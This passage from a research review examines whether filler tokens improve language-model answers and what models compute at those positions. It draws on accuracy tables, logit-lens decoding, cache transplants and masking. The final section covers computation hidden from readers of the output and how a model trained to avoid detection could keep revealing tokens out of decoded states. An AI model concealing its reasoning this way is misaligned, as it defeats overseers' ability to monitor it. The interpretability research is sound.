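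| Model | Arithmetic baseline | Change with filler | Multiplication baseline | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
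| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

Opus 4.5's gain on arithmetic is close to the 11.9 points that Greenblatt measured, so it is one of the better-established results in this area. The open-weights models gained almost nothing on arithmetic, though most of them gained on multiplication. They were already poor at arithmetic, and perhaps filler can't help a model that has no workable method for the task.

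The position of the filler mattered, as it had in Brauer and colleagues' tests. With the word "pause" repeated after the question, Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. With the same filler before the question, it gained 1.6 points on multiplication and lost 1.6 on arithmetic. As in Greenblatt's control, removing the mention of filler from the prompt made almost no difference.

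#### The best filler changes

Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, digits of pi, fruits and random tokens. When Qwen3-235B did multiplication, the best kind depended on the number of solved examples. Random numbers and digits of pi were among the most harmful with no examples but among the most helpful with ten. The choice of filler also mattered less with examples. With 100 filler tokens, the standard deviation of the effect across kinds was 5.2 points with no examples and 1.2 points with ten.

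The ranking also varied between models and tasks. Counting was the best filler for Opus 4.5, but it didn't help Qwen3-235B with ten examples. On a different task, which was to count the variables in a piece of code, all 17 kinds of filler helped Qwen3-235B. Different fillers of the same length worked about equally well for Opus 4.5 on competition problems, but not in general, which suggests that extra positions aren't all that matters.

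Some of the differences come from changes in the reply's format. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication with ten examples and no filler when the researchers ran it on their own machines. Nine of the 17 kinds of filler cut this score by more than 75 points. When the filler was a list of animals or fruits, the model wrote long replies rather than following the short answer format. Filler could also raise a score by making a model follow the format more reliably, so a gain doesn't by itself show that the model did any calculation while processing the filler.

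Training didn't strengthen the effect either. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning on problems with filler. This shifted the model towards certain kinds of filler, such as colours and fruits, but produced no lasting advantage from filler in later tests. Fine-tuning it on examples with filler also failed.

#### Models that reason anyway

Some models ignore the instruction and write out their reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, but this can distort the score. A model is more likely to reason when the problem is hard, so the remaining problems are easier than average.

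The researchers could measure this distortion for Opus 4.5. When the model had to generate the counting tokens itself, it reasoned openly in 61% of its replies to arithmetic problems and was right in 67.4% of the rest. When the researchers wrote "Answer:" for it, it almost never reasoned openly and scored 57% to 58%. Discarding the replies with open reasoning had therefore raised its score by about ten points, nearly as much as the real gain from filler.

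The companies behind Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't let users write the start of a reply, so this control wasn't possible for these models. Opus 4.6 appears to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but it reasoned openly in about 90% of replies when asked to generate filler, and much of that gain could be a selection effect.

GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on arithmetic and 98.5% on multiplication without filler, so filler could add almost nothing to its scores. Testing whether filler still helps later models such as GPT-6 Astra would require harder tasks.

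### Small models

In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) report the largest gain from filler tokens in their smallest model, whereas Greenblatt's results suggest that the ability to use filler tokens comes with scale. Jang and colleagues tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and ARC, without solved examples. They put spaces, line breaks, dots or similar tokens just before "Answer:". SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained up to 12.4 percentage points, from baselines of 41% and 43%. With spaces as filler, Llama-3.1-8B gained about 2.5 points on each set, and Qwen2.5-32B gained less than half a point.

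The claim that smaller models benefit most depends heavily on SmolLM2's results. Gemma-3-4B, the next smallest, lost two to three points on MMLU with spaces. The 12.4-point gain is also the best result from many combinations of token and length, and picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates the effect. Too much filler halved Llama's MMLU score, which fell from 65.0% to 32.5% with 2,048 spaces.

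Jang and colleagues compared only the probabilities that a model gave to the answer letters, so rambling replies can't explain the gains. But a weak model may favour one letter regardless of the question, and the gains might come from filler reducing this bias. Counting how often SmolLM2 chose each letter, with and without filler, would help test this.

Their mathematics results don't test filler as a replacement for reasoning, because those prompts already contained worked solutions.

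They also tested saved versions of OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model, from different stages of its training. Adding 64 line breaks lowered its ARC score for most of pretraining. The line breaks began to help slightly near the end of pretraining, and they added about one point throughout the later training on instructions. This small gain appeared without any training aimed at filler.

### Filler compared with written reasoning

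Opus 4.5 gives the clearest comparison between filler and a real chain of thought. On Greenblatt's competition problems, it scored 45.2% when it answered at once, 51.0% after counting to 300, and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Filler therefore raised the score about an eighth as much as reasoning did. The reasoning's greater length doesn't explain the difference, since counting to 3,000 worked no better than counting to 300.

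On short tasks, filler can provide a much larger share of the gain from written reasoning. It raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations by 30 points, from a baseline of 31%. Written reasoning could add at most 69 points, so filler provided at least 43% of that gain. By the same calculation, filler gave Opus 4.5 at least a third of the possible gain on four-digit multiplication. These problems take few steps, and a model may be close to solving them in a single pass.

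This limits the claim that the content of a chain of thought is secondary. In the tests with faulty worked examples, the model could still write useful reasoning of its own. With filler it can't, and it loses most of the gain on competition problems. What the model writes must therefore matter a great deal on those problems. The comparison can't show why, because replacing a chain of thought with numbers removes its stored results, any wording that triggers careful analysis, and every chance to correct a mistake at once.

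## What happens inside the model over filler tokens

Counting to 100 helps Opus 4.5 with arithmetic, but we can't tell from its score what the model does at those extra positions. One of two rival accounts is that the model uses them to compute something about the question, such as looking up tungsten's atomic number, 74.

On the second account, the added tokens change the model's general state in the same way regardless of the question. They could draw attention away from other text, move the answer to a later position, change the strength of the activations, or make the model more likely to keep to the answer format. Any of these could raise a score even if the dots stored no intermediate results, such as the number 74.

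### Keeping the question out of reach

A model can work on a question at the filler positions only if those positions can attend to the question. Researchers can block that attention by putting the filler before the question, or by leaving the filler in place and masking the question from it. In both cases the answer position can still attend to the filler, so the filler can still cause a general shift. Any remaining uplift can't come from work on the question at the filler positions.

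If the uplift disappears when the filler is moved, the result is harder to interpret. The shift might depend on having filler right before the answer, so moving the filler could remove the shift as well. Masking avoids this problem, but it imposes an attention pattern that was absent from training, which may itself hurt performance.

Brauer and colleagues found that filler before the question did not improve the performance of the models they tested, and Baherwani and colleagues found almost no improvement in Opus 4.5. Both results favour the first account but are not conclusive.

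### Attention through the dots

Brauer and colleagues measured attention from the answer position in DeepSeek V3. Between 70% and 90% goes to the instructions and worked examples, leaving around 20% for everything else. Without filler, attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. Adding 100 filler dots reduces this to 3–4% in the same layer, where the dots receive 18%. In the middle layers, the dots direct 5–12% of their attention to the question, and later dots also attend to earlier ones. Much of the information about the question could therefore reach the answer position through the dots.

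This pattern fits both accounts. Attention weights add up to 100%, so any added token takes some weight away from the rest of the text. A high weight on a dot therefore doesn't show that the dot holds useful information.

### Reading a dot with the logit lens

A model normally converts a residual-stream vector into next-token probabilities only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer:

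pₗ(t) = softmax(U · norm(zₗ(t)))

Here zₗ(t) is the vector for token t after layer l, and norm rescales it. The matrix U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If 74 is the most likely number at a filler dot after a question about tungsten, the vector there presumably encodes 74. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the method shows what information a vector contains, which may differ from the information the model uses.

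Brauer and colleagues applied the lens to sums of two atomic numbers, with ten dots as filler tokens. The table covers the 244 of 1,000 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly.

| Value | Where the lens finds it most often | Share of questions where it is the top number |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The label "Filler:" before the dots, layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | A dot, layer 51 | 57.8% |
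| Sum | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

The order is consistent with the limit on passing information through the cache. But the lens is unreliable in early layers, so the model may have found both numbers well before layer 50 without the lens detecting them.

Without filler, the lens shows both atomic numbers only weakly at the answer position, with no clear separation between them. Filler may help partly by giving each number its own position, where the other can't interfere with it.

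#### Facts without a sum

When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, it had usually still looked up both atomic numbers. Both were among the top two numbers at the filler positions in 55.4% of wrong cases and 34.0% of right ones. The sum was among the top ten in 15.3% of wrong cases and 54.1% of right ones. The atomic numbers are easier to find in the wrong cases because the sum doesn't take one of the top places. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern, so both models seem to fail at the addition rather than the lookups.

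This may explain why dots added only three points to DeepSeek V3's score on this task. More room for lookups helps little if the model struggles with the addition. Pan and colleagues describe a similar failure in Llama 2 models, which reliably recalled the linking fact in a two-step question but often failed to apply it.

Lookups do fail on other tasks. On questions asking for the last letter of a capital city, the city's name was harder to find in both models when they answered incorrectly than when they answered correctly.

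### Transplanting the cache

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information stored at the dots by copying it from one question to another. Suppose the target question asks for the age at which Mozart died plus 93 (128), and the donor question for the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107). They ran the model on both questions, replaced the keys and values at the dots in every layer of the target's KV cache with the donor's, and let the model answer.

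Both runs have the same dots and the same added number, so if the dots only shifted the model's general state, the transplant should not favor 107. Over 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, which is the best evidence for the first account. Rank 96 is already high in a vocabulary of 129,000, but the plausible answers are mostly numbers below 200, so the donor's answer moved from the middle of that group to near the top.

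The model gave the donor's answer outright in only 13% of cases, or 22% when it had answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly. The transplant leaves the question's own positions unchanged, so the answer position could receive 14 from the dots and still receive Mozart's 35 from elsewhere. The dots are evidently one of several sources for the answer. The transplants also don't show how much of the uplift comes from the dots' contents, because those contents could influence an answer without making it more accurate.

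Brauer and colleagues got a similar result on systems of equations, where the model computes the middle value instead of recalling it. In 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, but only 6.4% of cases changed to the donor's answer, and the rest of the changes were to some other answer.

#### Readable places and places that matter

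Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, found that the parts of a model where a behaviour is most visible aren't always the parts where intervening has the most effect. Brauer and colleagues checked for this by transplanting only some positions. They used pairs of two-fact sums that shared one element, with 50 dots.

Transplanting the 12 positions where the lens detected the first atomic number had 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. For the second number, transplanting 16 positions had 85% of the full effect. On this task, then, the positions where the lens can detect a number are largely the ones that influence the answer.

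### Decoding without the question

The lens results above depend on knowing which number to look for. Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the values from the hidden states alone:

1. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in layers 30 to 60.
2. They subtracted each token's average probability over all questions, to remove tokens that always score high.
3. They added up the remaining scores and kept the 50 highest tokens for each question.
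4. They gave this list to another language model, the judge, and asked what the first model had been thinking about. The judge saw neither the question nor the answer.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, this recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly, and a value counted as recovered if it was among the judge's first two guesses. When the judge received the list from a different question, it was right about 1% of the time.

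The judge's accuracy on atomic numbers somewhat overstates how well the method works. One list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "Np" and 93, from which a judge that knows chemistry can work out 5 and 93. But the question had named both elements, so the model could have copied their names at the dots. Only the numbers show that it looked something up. Removing all the words from the lists lowered the judge's accuracy from 82.3% to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3, and from 90.0% to 73.1% for Kimi K2.

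Systems of equations give cleaner evidence because the judge can't get any hints from their invented variable names. The next table shows how often the value from each step of such a chain was among the top five numbers in DeepSeek V3, measured without a judge. The example in the table is the problem that starts from bec = 50.

| Step | Number in the example | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Given in the prompt | 50 | 22% |
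| First product | 100 | 42% |
| Middle value | 79 | 95% |
| Second product | 158 | 86% |
| Answer | 129 | 65% |

The one number the model could simply have copied from the prompt is the one that appears least often. The dots mostly hold results.

### A single pass spread over many positions

Brauer and colleagues compared 500 systems of equations in each of three conditions. Their results did not fit the idea that the model writes a silent chain of thought over the dots, with 100 at one dot, 79 at a later one and so on.

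When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. When it answered immediately, in a single pass, the values appeared at the answer position, from the inputs in earlier layers to the answer in later ones. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots, so the filler run looked like the ordinary single pass with more positions to use.

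This is what we would expect if filler adds width but not depth. Pan and colleagues report that models answering two-step questions immediately also rely on depth, finding the linking fact in earlier layers and using it in later ones. They also describe a small Transformer, trained to find paths through trees, that climbed one level per layer and used certain tokens as working memory for separate branches. Filler tokens may serve a similar purpose in much larger models.

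Brauer and colleagues compare the averaged readouts by eye, on one task, and don't measure how similar they are. The comparison also doesn't explain why spreading out the same computation nearly doubles accuracy on these equations. The answer position might combine many imperfect computations of the same step, or some dots might finish a step a few layers earlier than the answer position would. Transplanting one layer at a time could help distinguish these explanations.

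### Slashes before the question

*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest defence of the second account. The researchers put a row of slashes between the instructions and the question, so the slash positions couldn't attend to the question that followed. Six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters still did slightly better. They gained 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.2 to 5.2 points on the AIME 2024 competition, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

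Their explanation starts with attention in the first layer. Slashes take a share of the attention that other tokens would have received, and since all the slashes carry the same information at that stage, they all contribute the same vector:

new output = λ × (old output) + b

If the slashes take 10% of a token's attention, λ is 0.9 and b is a tenth of the slash's vector. An old output of (2, 4) and a slash vector of (1, 0) then give a new output of (1.9, 3.6). Shi and colleagues found that the rest of the first layer then produced fewer activations near zero and more large ones. They suggest this helps because digits, operators and conjunctions have unusually many activations near zero, so a model may represent them too weakly.

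A method called ARM imitates the shift without any slashes. It finds activations near zero in the first layer and pushes them away from zero by random amounts. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.4% normally, 75.0% with slashes and 73.4% with ARM. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.0%, 44.9% and 45.8% in the same three conditions.

The evidence for this mechanism is weak. The researchers used different ARM settings for different models and benchmarks, and when they compared slashes with question marks, they reported the best length for each. Choosing settings this way tends to make noise look like small gains. Even at the best length, question marks lowered the smallest model's MATH-500 score from 63.6% to 58.2%. And two interventions that each add a point or two don't necessarily work in the same way.

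#### Written solutions after the slashes

These models also wrote out their reasoning, so their gains aren't uplift over a no-CoT baseline. The prompt told them to solve the problem carefully, and the paper's examples are full step-by-step solutions both with and without the slashes.

One problem asks for the smallest positive c in y = a sin(bx + c) + d, given the graph of 2 sin(3x + π) + 1. Without slashes, the model wrote that the curve starts at its maximum when x = 0, and chose π/2. With slashes, it wrote that the curve starts at its minimum, and chose π, the correct answer. Both solutions contain a false step, because the curve starts halfway between its maximum and minimum. The slashes changed which solution the model wrote, and in this case the new one happened to reach the correct answer.

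A small disturbance early in the network can affect hundreds of later tokens in this way. ARM also made the models' solutions more varied and raised the chance that at least one of three attempts was right. That could be a benefit, but it comes through the written text.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored zero when the input ended in slashes because it kept repeating them, so this result doesn't contradict the tests in which only filler after the question helps. Brauer and colleagues prevented the repetition with worked examples and a prompt for the answer.

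### Words that work and words that don't

Baherwani and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3-235B while it counted the variables in short pieces of code. They compared a list of animals with Fibonacci numbers as filler, because the animals helped a great deal on this task and the Fibonacci numbers helped little.

They first trained probes to predict the right answer from the average activation over the filler. Chance accuracy was 20%. At layer 75 of 94, a probe was 70.0% accurate with animals as filler and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 56.0% without filler. The filler that helped more also carried more information about the answer, as the first account predicts, though the model may not use that information.

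They then replaced the activations at the Fibonacci numbers with those from the animals, one layer at a time. Doing this at any layer up to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. At layer 50 it recovered 54%, and from layer 70 onward it recovered nothing. They conclude that the benefit arises in early layers, but replacing activations in the lowest layers is nearly the same as replacing the words, so high recovery there is almost inevitable. The decline is more informative because it suggests that, between about layers 30 and 70, later positions read the information they use from the filler.

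The order of the filler tokens also mattered, which neither account explains. Fifty animal tokens followed by fifty Fibonacci tokens kept most of the benefit, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

### Uplift without access to the question

The masking experiments used the same model on four-digit multiplication. In the table, "blocked" is the text that the filler tokens couldn't attend to. The first row comes from separate runs with a much higher baseline, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

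| Worked examples | Filler | Blocked | No filler | Filler, unmasked | Filler, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Counting | All earlier text | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| None | Counting | All earlier text | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| None | Counting | The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Ten | Random numbers | The question | 63.9% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Ten | Random numbers | All earlier text | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |

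Nearly all the uplift survived in every row. When only the question is blocked, the filler tokens might still get information about it through the tokens in between, but blocking all earlier text prevents this. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so no single row is strong evidence, but the results are consistent across rows. In these settings, the model can't have been working on the multiplication at the filler tokens. Baherwani and colleagues suggest a change in how the model distributes attention, or an effect of position, but don't decide between them.

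### Where each account fits

The first account fits DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on short sums and equations, where the transplants show that the answer depends on the information held at particular dots. The second fits Qwen3-235B on multiplication, and Qwen3.5-397B, where some kinds of filler broke the answer format. For variable counting in Qwen3-235B, the probe results somewhat favor the first account but can't rule out a general shift.

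Filler can improve performance on the same task for different reasons in different models. Opus 4.5 also improved at multiplication, but lost nearly all of the gain when the filler came before the question. Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect its activations, so this position test is the main evidence about how it uses filler. Masking the dots in DeepSeek V3 on the equations would be especially useful because it would show how much of the 30-point gain depends on attention to the question.

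### What "hidden" means

Brauer and colleagues call the computation over dots hidden because someone reading the output sees only dots. But someone with access to the hidden states can recover most of the values on these tasks, so the computation is not necessarily hidden from the developer or from anyone who runs an open-weights model.

With a closed model, outsiders can see only how filler changes the output. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products that got an "N/A" from 33.5% to 44.5%, and the model's multiplication was no less accurate. Nothing in the text shows the model checking whether the product is odd. This check is easy because a product is odd only if both numbers are. Filler brought no significant gain on two harder rules.

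The decoding also worked under favourable conditions. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values have names, and none of the models had an incentive to conceal them. The logit lens can show only single tokens, so it may show "black" where the model represents "black hole". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives this example and offers a method for reading whole phrases. A goal or an intention to deceive may have no such name, and a model trained to avoid detection could keep revealing tokens from appearing in the decoded output.
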